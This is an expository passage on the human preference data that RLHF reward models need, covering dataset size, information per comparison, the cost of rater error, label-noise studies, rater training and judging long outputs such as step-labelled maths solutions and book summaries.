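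No comparable figures are available for the newest commercial models. Lambert writes that nobody outside the companies knows how they balance human and AI labels. As of 2026, no open model had come with both its full human preference data and the collection methods. Lambert names the HelpSteer series, which now includes HelpSteer3-Preference, as the largest recent release of human preference data for models. Many newer teams use AI labels or somebody else's reward model instead.

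### Breadth of prompts

A chat model has to do many kinds of tasks, such as writing stories, answering questions and rewriting emails. Among the customer prompts for InstructGPT's reward model, 46% were requests for a piece of writing, 12% were open questions, 11% were requests for ideas and only 4% were requests for a summary. If all 33,000 prompts had this mix, about 1,400 were requests for summaries. Stiennon's group had used 65,000 comparisons for summaries of Reddit posts alone.

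InstructGPT needed so few judgments per task because many qualities of a good answer are the same across tasks, such as following the instruction and not making things up. Other qualities are specific to one task, such as variety in a list of ideas or adding nothing to an extract from a document. Each new kind of request brings some standards that earlier judgments did not cover, so the number of judgments needed rises even if no single request is hard.

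Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, used mathematics problems to test whether a reward model benefits more from additional questions or from additional solutions to the same questions. They had 11,000 questions with up to 40 solutions to each, so they could build a set of 55,000 training examples from all the questions with five solutions each, or from an eighth of the questions with 40 each. At equal sizes, the sets with more questions consistently produced the better reward model, which the researchers tested by having it pick the best of 4 or 64 solutions. With 40 solutions per question, performance improved almost linearly as they added questions. Solutions in mathematics are right or wrong, so the experiment doesn't cover differences of taste, but its result is easy to apply by collecting judgments on new prompts before collecting more on old ones.

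*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trains reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a simulated rater, always with 300 comparisons per prompt, so its smallest budget covers two prompts and its largest covers 1,000. A reward model would probably learn more from 600 judgments spread over 600 prompts than from 600 on two prompts.

Some evidence, however, suggests that narrower data can work about as well. Wang's group trained one reward model on votes from all of StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, and another on votes from its mathematics forum alone. The mathematics model predicted people's choices between chatbot answers 62.9% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the other model, and did almost as well on a broad benchmark. Voters on the mathematics forum apparently favor many of the qualities people want in any answer. Breadth may matter less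 with hundreds of thousands of pairs, as in this experiment, than with a few thousand.

Hou's group did find a plateau in policy training, where they used more than 200,000 prompts and the reward model did all the scoring. Results on mathematics and programming improved quickly at first and then barely at all, while the reward kept rising. These prompts carry no human judgments, so the plateau does not show that further judgments would be wasted. Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward model caused it, and more or better judgments might reduce those errors. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a similar result with a method that selects the prompts for policy training. Raising the share of newly collected prompts from 10% to 20% or 50% made the policy worse, and the paper concludes that good prompts are scarce.

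### Small curated sets and very large ones

Most of the evidence that more preference data can bring little gain comes from Shen and colleagues, who trained reward models of up to 7 billion parameters on increasingly large subsets of four public datasets. Three consisted largely of human judgments, while AI models produced both the answers and the rankings in the fourth, UltraFeedback. More data helped on test pairs from the same dataset, though the larger models gained less from each doubling. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, more data did not help for most datasets and tasks, and sometimes hurt. Often 10,000 examples were enough. In one comparison, 10,000 examples from a safety dataset did better than 140,000 from Anthropic's data.

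The two results are consistent if additional judgments mostly teach a model patterns specific to one dataset. The Skywork team found an extreme case when they trained the same kind of reward model on each of about 40 public datasets. The model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data predicted people's choices on Chatbot Arena 42% of the time, which is below chance. The one trained on 100,000 Arena votes reached 69%, the highest of any, but did poorly on tests with objectively correct answers. A model trained on all the datasets together had a slightly lower average score than the best model trained on just one.

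The same team showed that label quality was a bigger problem than the number of pairs. Adding 12 million uncleaned public pairs, most with AI-written answers, to a starting set of about 80,000 did not improve the reward model. The team then had people check a small part of the data, and language models and earlier reward models used those checks to keep, correct or discard the rest. After this cleaning, performance rose steadily as pairs were added. About 290,000 cleaned pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion. The final set has 26 million pairs, of which people checked at most 2%.

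How those people worked made a large difference. In one test, when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, as in most projects, their work raised the reward model's average score by 0.4 points. Adding a written guideline for each pair increased the gain to 1.1 points, and adding search engines and AI assistants for checking facts and code increased it to 3.2. The team recommends about 100,000 carefully chosen human-checked pairs, which would cost $50,000 at 50 cents each. Because the annotators mainly checked pairs with clear answers, 100,000 may be too few where taste matters more.

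WorldPM uses human labels on a much larger scale, but nobody commissioned them. Wang and colleagues took 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange and counted the one with more net votes as the winner. They trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on these pairs, and the results depended on the kind of test:

- All the models kept getting better at spotting answers with planted errors or answers that missed the point.
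- On questions with a correct answer, the largest model improved throughout and the smallest did not improve on any test.
- On tests of what people or AI judges simply like, no model kept improving with more data.

The model needed some of the millions of pairs to unlearn the shortcut of favouring longer answers. Very early in training, it was right 82% of the time when voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. Later training mostly raised the second figure, slowly. That helps on questions of fact, but some raters and AI judges like longer answers, and a model that no longer favours length agrees with them less often.

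The forum votes were more useful as a first stage of training, before a smaller set of judgments. The table shows the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy after training on three such sets, with and without the votes first.

| Final training set | Labels | People's choices, without votes | People's choices, with votes | Correct maths answers, without votes | Correct maths answers, with votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
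| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | Trained annotators | 64.8% | 66.7% | 69.9% | 77.2% |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | AI | 65.1% | 66.9% | 72.8% | 78.2% |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | Described as human, sources not listed | 68.1% | 68.9% | 79.4% | 83.0% |

Wang and colleagues describe all three sets as human, although UltraFeedback's labels come from AI. Without the votes, going from 7,000 pairs to 800,000, more than a hundredfold increase, added 3.4 points in predicting people's choices. Stiennon's trend would give about the same gain for an eightfold increase. The sets also differ in quality and subject, so size alone doesn't explain the gap. Training on 7,000 expert comparisons with the votes gave better results on both tests than training on 100,000 AI-labelled pairs without them.

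## What one comparison tells, and what rater error costs

If 7,000 careful human labels can do nearly as well as 100,000 AI labels, some labels are more useful than others. Rater error explains part of the difference. A choice between two outputs carries little information, and a rater's mistakes reduce it further.

### At most one bit

A two-way answer carries at most one bit of information, as much as the result of a fair coin toss. It carries less when the reward model could have predicted the answer, and less again when the rater sometimes errs. Suppose every pair has a right answer and the rater misses it with probability e. On average, the answer then carries

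$$I = H(q) - H(e), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, where q is the chance, judging by the reward model beforehand, that the rater will choose A. With even odds and no errors this is 1 bit. With even odds and a 10% error rate it is 0.53. If the reward model is already 90% sure that A is right, the same rater's answer adds only 0.21.

Ibarz and colleagues estimate that comparisons yield a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time, which fits their rate of 750 labels an hour. Comparisons yield less in games where points are rare, because the reward model soon predicts a tie. At most one bit per comparison, the 65,000 Reddit comparisons contain no more than 65,000 bits, or about 8 kilobytes, the size of a text file of some 1,300 words. That is far too little to teach a network what a summary is, but it may be enough for a network that can already read to learn which summaries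 people like.

Choosing the best of N outputs gives up to log₂ N bits, or 2 bits for four options. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends a larger N when human labels are the scarce resource, especially for images, which people can compare at a glance. The advice is less attractive for text, because picking the best of 16 essays means reading all 16 for at most 4 bits. The paper counts log₂ N pairwise comparisons to find the best of N, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. The number of comparisons is N − 1, one for each match.

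### Bounds for simple rewards

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, work out how many comparisons a simple kind of reward needs. They assume that d known numbers, the features, describe each output and that the reward is a weighted sum of them, so only the d weights are unknown. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, fitting the weights θ to n comparisons gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

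$$\|\hat\theta - \theta\|_{\Sigma} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The left-hand side is the typical (root-mean-square) error in the predicted reward gaps, over the pairs that the raters saw. Twice as many features therefore require about twice as many comparisons for the same error, and halving the error requires four times as many. No method can beat this rate in the worst case for the quality of the resulting policy.

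The restriction to pairs that the raters saw matters because a policy is trained to produce outputs with a high predicted reward, and those may be unlike anything in the comparisons. The guarantee extends to the policy only under a coverage condition, which requires the compared pairs to differ in the features that distinguish the best policy's outputs. For example, if good answers are often funny but no two compared answers differed in humour, the comparisons can't determine the weight on humour.

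Even with coverage, choosing the output with the highest predicted reward can fail. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four options in which this rule loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, no matter how many comparisons it uses. An option that raters rarely saw can have the highest predicted reward by chance. If the rule instead lowers an option's score when its reward is uncertain, the loss shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. Zhu and colleagues offer this as a rationale for the KL penalty, which also keeps the policy near familiar outputs.

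These bounds concern a fixed set of comparisons. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that when the policy is still practising, longer practice need not require more judgments. They place a program between the rater and the learning algorithm to keep track of every reward function that fits the answers so far. When the algorithm needs a reward for some behaviour, the program checks whether those functions nearly agree about it. If they do, the program supplies a reward without a new judgment. Otherwise the rater compares that behaviour with a fixed reference several times, and the program discards the functions that no longer fit.

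The number of questions then depends on how complex the reward might be and how precisely the algorithm must estimate it, but not on how long the algorithm practises. The number can still be large. For a game with a finite list of situations and moves, the number of questions guaranteed to be enough grows with the square of the number of situation–move combinations, while the practice needed grows only in proportion to the number of combinations.

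The same paper shows that if a rater always picks the better option, however small the difference, the answers may never reveal which policy is best, because they show the order of the options but not how far apart they are. This is the same problem as with 11 points and 100 points in the Atari games. Some inconsistency is useful because a rater who wavers between two options reveals that they are close.

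None of this gives a usable number for a neural network. Zhu's group treats the features as fixed, whereas a reward model adjusts its features as it trains. For Ziegler's GPT-2, with its 1,280 features, the right d might be 1,280, or far more because the rest of the network changes too, or far less because pretraining has already concentrated what matters in a few directions. The constants are also loose. In the detailed version of the bound, raising the largest possible reward from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of comparisons needed for the guarantee by nearly 900. Both papers also assume that people's choices reflect some reward of the given form. The bounds are more useful for identifying what makes a task require more comparisons, such as many separate qualities to weigh, than for deciding how many to collect.

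### The price of random mistakes

The cost of random mistakes is easier to work out. Take a pair that is nearly tied, so that a careful rater would choose A with probability ½ + s, where s is small. A rater who gives the opposite of the careful answer with probability e chooses A with probability

$$(1-e)\left(\tfrac12 + s\right) + e\left(\tfrac12 - s\right) = \tfrac12 + (1-2e)\,s$$

The mistakes shrink the signal from s to (1 − 2e)s. The random scatter in the average of n answers is about 1/(2√n) either way. For the weaker signal to stand out as clearly, √n must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e), so the number of labels must grow by

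$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

A rater error rate of 10% multiplies the number of judgments needed by 1.6, and a rate of 25% multiplies it by 4. At a rate of 50%, no number of judgments is enough.

Project teams rarely know e, but they often measure a, the rate at which two raters agree. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each errs independently at rate e, a = (1 − e)² + e². Rearranging gives 2a − 1 = (1 − 2e)², and the multiplier becomes 1/(2a − 1).

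| Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Implied error rate | Labels needed, relative to perfect raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers on summaries, after discussing the pair | 95% | 3% | 1.1 times |
| The best labelers with researchers, easiest summary pairs | 85% | 8% | 1.4 times |
| Labelers with researchers, a typical set of summaries | 77% | 13% | 1.9 times |
| Researchers with each other, the same summaries | 73% | 16% | 2.2 times |
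| The weakest labelers with researchers, hardest summary pairs | 65% | 23% | 3.3 times |
| Crowdworkers with researchers, chat | 63% | 25% | 3.8 times |

The summary figures come from Stiennon and colleagues, and the chat figure comes from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Anthropic chose its crowdworkers mainly for their writing ability and did not screen them for agreement. Agreement on chat can be higher. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and that a second group, who had labelled none of the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time.

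The multipliers depend on strong assumptions. They count all disagreement as error, though people can also disagree because they want different things. They also assume both raters are equally error-prone. If the raters have different error rates, e₁ and e₂, then 2a − 1 equals (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂). If Anthropic's researchers had never made a mistake, 63% agreement would mean the crowdworkers were wrong 37% of the time, and the multiplier would be about 15 instead of 3.8.

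Rater errors also raise the number of labels needed by a larger factor when the pair is not close. If a careful rater would choose A 95% of the time, a 10% error rate multiplies the number of labels needed to measure the gap by about 4, compared with 1.6 for a close pair. A vote for B would normally be strong evidence that the gap is smaller than it seemed, but from a careless rater it may only be a mistake.

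### Human mistakes in games

The Atari experiments offer a rough check. Christiano and colleagues found that human labels often performed about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels, so 5,500 human labels were equivalent to about 3,300 error-free ones. This multiplier of 1.7 would correspond to an error rate of 11%. Ibarz and colleagues measured error rates of 5% to 10% among their raters, which imply multipliers of 1.2 to 1.6. In Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, so the multiplier ranged from 1 to 2.

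The match is encouraging but loose. Christiano's group did only one run per game with human labels. They suggested that, besides mistakes, the gap might come from contractors labelling the same run inconsistently, or from their uneven hours, which meant that many labels came from the same narrow stretch of play.

Ibarz's group also deliberately added mistakes to simulated answers. Error rates like those of their human raters made little difference in most games but did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge, probably because points are so rare there that only a few labels carry any information about them. A few hundred mistakes average out across thousands of informative labels, but a handful can hide the reward when there are only a few dozen. The multiplier describes an average over many labels, so it is of little use when few of them are informative.

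### Flipped labels in language models

To study the effect of rater error on language models, researchers usually take an existing dataset and swap the winner and loser in a random share of pairs. These flips come on top of any mistakes already in the data. Because the factors (1 − 2e) multiply, flipping 20% of labels should multiply the number of comparisons needed by 2.8, and flipping 40% should multiply it by 25, however noisy the original labels were.

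Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in four datasets, and their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. They call the datasets "extremely noise invariant", which seems overstated, since guessing gives 50% accuracy. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, keeping 90% of it leaves 63%, so the model loses about a third of its advantage over guessing.

Rater errors also do damage that accuracy doesn't measure. Random flips move every probability towards 50% but not past it, so a pair that people would split 90% to 10% looks like 66% to 34% when 30% of the labels are flipped. The reward model still picks the right winner but with less confidence, and Shen's group saw its predictions bunch around 50% in this way. The predicted reward gaps also shrink, so a policy gains less from producing the better output.

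Two studies of DPO measured the effect on the finished policy. The figures are win rates, which can be compared within a row but not between the studies.

| Study and data | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), Anthropic chat data | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| The same study, Reddit summaries | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
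| *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), Anthropic chat data | 84.5% | 81.8% | 79.6% |
| The same study, a second dataset | 60.3% | 58.3% | 55.5% |

Flipping 40% of the labels in Anthropic's data lowered results by 16 points in one study and 5 in the other, so the effect depends heavily on the model and the test. Both results are compatible with the multiplier. By the formula, 100,000 comparisons with 40% flipped are worth about 4,000 unflipped ones, and Ziegler's group found that results suffered only below about 5,000. Large datasets can tolerate a lot of random error because they have more labels than they need. A small project doesn't have that margin. If it has 2,000 labels and a quarter of them are wrong, they are worth 500 correct ones.

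Can better training recover the loss? One standard correction applies when the flip rate ε is known. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it as

$$\text{loss}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\text{loss}(w,l) - \varepsilon\,\text{loss}(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

where loss(w, l) is the ordinary loss and loss(l, w) is the loss with the two outputs swapped. On average this equals the loss on clean labels. But dividing by 1 − 2ε enlarges the random scatter along with the signal, so the correction cannot bring back the lost information. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, it reached 79.7% on Anthropic's data with 40% flipped, practically the same as plain DPO.

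Other methods try to find the individual labels that are wrong. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each comparison a weight. The weight falls when the partly trained model strongly contradicts the label, and it can fall far enough to reverse the label. In tests with 10% to 30% of the labels flipped, ordinary DPO got steadily worse as more labels were flipped, but the weighted version's win rate did not fall. The weighted version also did better than DPO trained on the unflipped labels, which is possible because the original data probably contain mistakes that the method can correct.

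This works for blatant mistakes, but Luo and colleagues also prove that a single label cannot reveal a mistake on a close pair. Suppose the true reward gap is d and a label is as likely to be flipped as not. Even someone who knew the true reward would misjudge whether the label was flipped with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 27% at a gap of 1 and 5% at a gap of 3. Finding every flip among 65,000 comparisons would require gaps of about 11, where people almost always agree.

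### Errors that raters share

All of this concerns mistakes that fall at random. If raters lean the same way, the typical squared error of an estimate from n labels looks like

$$b^2 + \frac{v}{n}$$

where v is the random part and b is the shared bias. More labels shrink only the second term. Ziegler's labelers, who rewarded copying, are one example. The Atari raters who trained Pong and Breakout are another: they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy sometimes found it worthwhile to drop the ball and collect an easy hit at the restart. More answers from the same people would have taught the same lesson more firmly.

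A method that copes with random labeling errors can fail when the errors follow a pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) compared the two kinds of error by training a model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's data, with labels flipped either at random or according to length, so that shorter answers tended to win. Dr. DPO, a variant of DPO built to withstand noisy labels, did worse than plain DPO when 20% or more of the labels had length-dependent flips. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, where 40% of the labels in Anthropic's data were flipped at random, Dr. DPO had a win rate of 81.6%, compared with 69.8% for plain DPO.

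Shared bias may also explain why the 12 million uncleaned pairs in *Skywork-Reward-V2* hardly helped. If 40% of those pairs had been wrong at random, they would still have been as informative as 480,000 correct ones. Systematic errors, or differences between these pairs and those in the tests, are more likely causes than random errors.

Agreement rates don't reveal shared bias, because raters with the same bias agree with each other. Detecting it requires an outside check. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, study a case where people choose which of two AI-generated guesses is closer to the truth. They prove that unless the data also include some true answers, the estimate does not converge to the right value, however many comparisons people make. *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about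 annotators who estimate what would have happened if a system had acted differently. As annotations accumulate, the error levels off at an amount determined by the annotators' bias, and if that bias is large enough, it is best to collect no annotations.

### Another label or another pair

When labelers' mistakes are random, a project can either ask several people about each pair or use the same number of labels on new pairs. In the summary project, taking the majority of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. This is close to the roughly 78% expected if the labelers' mistakes were independent, which suggests that they nearly were.

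Stiennon's group nonetheless collected one label for most pairs, and the arithmetic supports this choice. At 72% agreement, a single label is worth 0.44 of a perfect one. A majority vote of three labels on the same pair is worth about 0.72, while three labels on three different pairs are worth 1.32 in total. Both options take the same labour, since each new rater has to read the post anyway.

New pairs also help because a reward model scores all outputs on a common scale, so every comparison that includes output A helps to estimate A's score. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares this with a model that learns each pair separately. The separate model can represent preferences that go in circles, but it cannot use labels from one pair to learn about another. With K outputs and the same total number of labels, the bound on its largest error is about √K times as large, or about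 4 times as large for 16 outputs.

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a different kind of labelling. It predicts how a panel of annotators will label emotions in conversations. On one collection, the first extra label on an item reduced the prediction loss by 0.583 and the second by 0.221. In all 15 settings tested, spreading a fixed budget over more items worked better than concentrating it on fewer, and the difference was statistically significant in 14.

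Repeated labels are still worth buying for test sets, where a wrong label distorts every later measurement, and for monitoring raters. To monitor theirs, Stiennon et al. drew 10% to 20% of each labeler's questions from a shared pool. Discarding the labels that raters were less confident about made their reward model less accurate, and dropping the raters who agreed least with others did not help. A possible reason is that, by the formula, even a label from the 65% row of the table is worth 0.3 of a perfect one, and discarding it saves no money once it has been paid for.

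### Training the raters

Training raters before collecting labels can make each label more informative. Stiennon's researchers first compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements, then wrote instructions. New labelers did a paid trial on a shared set of comparisons, with immediate feedback on which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Before each comparison, labelers wrote down what they thought each summary meant without seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading it. The researchers kept the good labelers throughout the project and let the weakest go.

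The gains from training raters can be large. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset about the safety of chatbot answers, agreement in inspected batches rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months. If the judgments had been two-way choices between outputs, raising agreement from 65% to 90% would have cut the labels needed by more than half. Two months of training may cost more than it saves if a project needs only a few thousand labels, but it is probably worth the money for a hundred thousand.

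A clearer question can also help. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that raters who gave one overall verdict agreed 61.7% of the time, while raters who judged helpfulness and safety separately agreed 69.0% and 66.5% of the time. The multiplier falls from 4.3 to 2.6 and 3.0, but developers now need two sets of labels, so total rating time falls only if answering both questions takes much less than twice as long as answering one. Developers also get two rewards, which they can weigh against each other later.

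Early disagreements in the BeaverTails project were partly about whether a factually wrong answer counts as harmful, and about how an assistant should discuss gun control or the legalisation of marijuana. The researchers attributed these disagreements to overly simple criteria. Stricter criteria make raters more consistent on such questions, so the reward model needs fewer labels to learn the answer, but that answer is the one the researchers wrote into the criteria.

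## Longer outputs

The raters in the robot experiments watched clips of a second or two. In other projects, people judge the summary of a whole book, or the full record of an AI agent's work on a programming task. Longer outputs can make reward learning harder in three ways. Each judgment takes more time, the reward model has to learn which part of the output led to the rater's judgment, and the outputs differ in more ways, so raters find it harder to choose between them.

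### How long a clip should be

Very short outputs are worth lengthening. Christiano and colleagues tested single frames in place of 1.5-second clips, which hold 15 to 60 time steps depending on the robot. With 700 simulated answers in each case, single frames gave much worse results, and the researchers concluded that matching the clips would have taken significantly more comparisons. They ran this test only on robot tasks because the Atari reward model needs several frames at once.

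The reward model generally learned more per clip but less per frame from longer clips. This is partly because an answer holds at most one bit, however many frames it covers, and partly because neighbouring frames look much alike.

Human time, by contrast, grew steadily with clip length only past a certain length. Below it, raters needed a while just to understand what was going on, so cutting a clip further saved them no time. Christiano's group aimed for clips of about that length, because shorter ones would have provided less information for the same effort, while longer ones would have taken more time and added less and less information per second. Earlier projects had asked people to compare whole runs. The group collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as those projects in less than ten times the human time.

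The right length also depends on how much a rater needs to see. Longer Atari clips were often easier to compare because they gave more context, and the 1.7-second length the group chose may have been too short for Q\*bert.

### One answer for many steps

Suppose an assistant books train tickets and a traveller compares two bookings. Booking A has a morning train, a window seat and a refundable ticket. Booking B has an evening train, an aisle seat and a cheaper ticket. The traveller picks A only because of the morning train. The reward model's training data includes the answer but not the reason, so training has to determine which choices deserve the credit, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. If the reward is a sum over the three choices, this answer raises the scores of all three equally. Only further comparisons can correct that. When seats vary independently of trains,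 window seats lose about as often as they win, and the changes to their score cancel out.

The problem grows with the number of choices that matter. Suppose two bookings differ in several equally important choices, and the traveller picks the booking that is better on most of them. The table shows how often the traveller picks the booking with the better train. The last column uses the same rule as for rater error, that halving a signal quadruples the number of labels needed to detect it.

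| Choices that differ | Booking with the better train wins | Labels needed to see the effect, relative to three choices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 1 |
| 9 | 64% | 3.3 times |
| 27 | 58% | 10 times |
| 99 | 54% | 39 times |

The number of labels needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of choices, and no faster, because each label gives information about all the choices at once. This is much less of a problem for robot clips, since one rule (for Cheetah, that faster is better) applies to every frame.

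How bad can it get? Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a fairly reassuring bound. For outputs of H steps and n comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, the error in the predicted reward gaps is at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}$$

if the range of possible rewards and the set of possible policies stay fixed. C measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which the new policy takes some step in some situation more often than the policy that produced the compared outputs. Twice as many steps can therefore raise the guaranteed budget eightfold, which is a lot, but far less than exponential growth. If the new policy had to resemble the old one over whole outputs, the factor could explode: doubling the chance of each of 20 steps makes that particular sequence about a million times as likely.

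The proof relies on many outputs passing through the same situation. A reward model could overrate the first half of an output, underrate the second half by the same amount, and still get the total right. But if many different first halves lead into a situation and many different second halves follow it, these errors can't cancel in every combination unless they are nearly constant. The argument is weaker for text because a language model's situation is everything written so far. Two different texts rarely lead to the same situation, so coverage of single steps amounts to coverage of whole outputs.

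*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) studies a harsher case, where the label records only whether the final result is right and each later step blurs the difference between good and bad earlier ones. In one example, each step loses 15% of the signal and there are 10,000 final results to learn from. The quality of a step can then be learned only if it lies within about 47 steps of the end. By the same formula, another 10,000 results would extend that range by about four steps. Emadi notes that the bound of Jia and colleagues doesn't help here, because C grows exponentially with length. Checking the work at intermediate points does help, and evenly spaced checks are best if every step blurs the signal equally.

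### Labels for each step

The most direct remedy is to ask people to judge individual steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) showed labelers solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written for competition-style mathematics problems. The labelers marked each step as good, bad or neutral and stopped at the first bad one. This produced 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, or about 11 per solution.

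The researchers compared the resulting reward model with one trained only on whether the final answer was right. Each model picked the best of 100 solutions to questions from recent science and mathematics exams. The model trained on step labels picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the other model, even though the latter was trained on about ten times as many solutions. The two training sets also differed in other ways, so the researchers ran a second test in which a simulated rater gave both kinds of label to the same solutions. Step labels produced the better model at every dataset size.

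They attribute the advantage of labelling steps to credit assignment. On hard problems most solutions contain an error somewhere, so the verdict "wrong" is predictable and adds little information. Identifying the first error among ten steps, or finding none, can provide up to 3.5 bits, compared with up to 1 bit for a verdict on the whole solution. A correct answer can also hide faulty reasoning, which *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) counts among the main reasons for labelling steps.

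The figure of 800,000 overstates how much human work the method takes. Without an answer key, a rater has to find a mistake to know that a solution is wrong, so judging a whole solution takes about as much work as marking its steps up to the first error. The 75,000 solutions are therefore the better number to compare with the counts of judgments used elsewhere. When a program can check the answer, as it can for most of these problems, verdicts on whole solutions need no human work, so the benefit of step labels has to justify all the work of collecting them. On easier, grade-school problems, an earlier study by Uesato and colleagues found that both kinds of label led to similar final accuracy, though step labels required less data.

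The way step scores are combined also matters. If each of 100 steps is correct 99% of the time, the average solution has 99 correct steps, but only 37% of solutions are correct throughout. Lightman's group therefore multiplied the probabilities that each step is correct instead of adding them.

Experts who can label steps are hard to find in large numbers, a problem that *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) set out to avoid. One common substitute is to let the model finish a solution many times from a given step and count how often it succeeds, which works only when a program can check the result. Jia and colleagues prove that the right reward for a step is the change it makes to the chance of success, and that using the chance itself as the reward can produce a worse policy. In *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models to search for documents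 before answering, a language model labelled the steps instead. The researchers labelled 50 runs themselves, and their labels matched the language model's on 84% of steps.

### Style and summaries

Length may explain why 5,000 labels were enough for style, while 60,000 gave mixed results for summaries. For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues gave GPT-2 a story excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had it write the next 24. Its summaries ran to 75 tokens and condensed texts of up to 500 tokens. A rater choosing among four outputs read at most about 160 tokens in the style tasks and about 800 for summaries.

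That makes each judgment slower, but it is weak evidence that summaries need more judgments. If labels grew in proportion to the length of the output, 5,000 would become about 16,000. The bound that grows with the cube of the number of steps would allow 150,000, so we can't determine the number from theory. Stiennon and colleagues worked with summaries of only 24 to 48 tokens but used about as many labels as Ziegler's group, and neither group showed that it needed all of its labels.

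Random rater error doesn't explain the gap either. Two of Ziegler's researchers picked the same output about 60% of the time on both tasks. According to the paper's main text, hired raters matched the researchers 38% of the time on cheerful continuations and 46% on summaries, so they were, if anything, less reliable on continuations, the task that needed fewer labels. But a table in the appendix lists those figures as agreement among the raters, and gives their agreement with the researchers as 44% on continuations and 38% on summaries. If the table is right, raters agreed with each other about summaries more than they agreed with the researchers. A shared habit such as rewarding copying would produce that pattern, though the sample is small enough that it could be chance. The researchers blame data quality.

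The tasks differed in other ways that probably mattered more. For style, raters judged a single quality, such as cheerfulness, which GPT-2 could already recognise. A summary has to be accurate, cover the important points, read well and avoid repetition. If two outputs differ in five independent qualities, one is better on all five only about 6% of the time. Otherwise, the rater has to decide which qualities matter most, and the reward model has to learn that trade-off as well as the qualities themselves.

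Even Ziegler's group found it hard to choose between summaries. They suggest asking raters to describe a problem with a summary instead. Two people who disagree about the worst problem may still agree that each has found a real one.

### A book in pieces

When people summarize a whole book, reading takes nearly all the time. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), labelers needed over 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarize it. The researchers avoided most of this reading by splitting the task. A program cut each book into about 200 passages of some 600 tokens, and a model summarized each passage. The model then summarized those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and so on until one summary covered the book.

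Raters compared summaries of a passage, or of a group of earlier summaries, without reading the book. Each comparison of passage summaries took 1.8 minutes when the rater judged three summaries of the same passage in one sitting. In the time it takes to collect 100,000 labels this way, people could read and summarize at most 2,000 books.

Splitting also removes much of the credit assignment problem, because the model gets a separate reward for each piece. A model trained only on labels from the opening part of each book did about as well on whole books as one trained on labels from all parts.

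Summarizing a book in pieces can lose whatever spans several of them. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model, which saw only that passage, reported a marriage proposal. Raters judged each summary against the text it was written from, which could itself be a summary, so earlier mistakes could carry over without being penalized. Raters also agreed with each other less when the summaries they had to work from were less coherent. Just over 5% of the best model's book summaries scored 6 out of 7, as some human summaries did, but its average was well below human level.

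For the final test, two people read each of 40 books. They agreed on which machine summary was better nearly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for labelers of Reddit summaries. The models in this test differed widely in size and training, which probably made many of the choices easy.

### Judging an agent's work

An agent carries out a task over many steps, for example by running code or clicking through websites. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which people took about two hours to annotate one attempt by an agent at a programming problem from SWE-bench. An experienced engineer would need about an hour to solve the problem. At two hours each, 5,000 judgments would take 10,000 hours.

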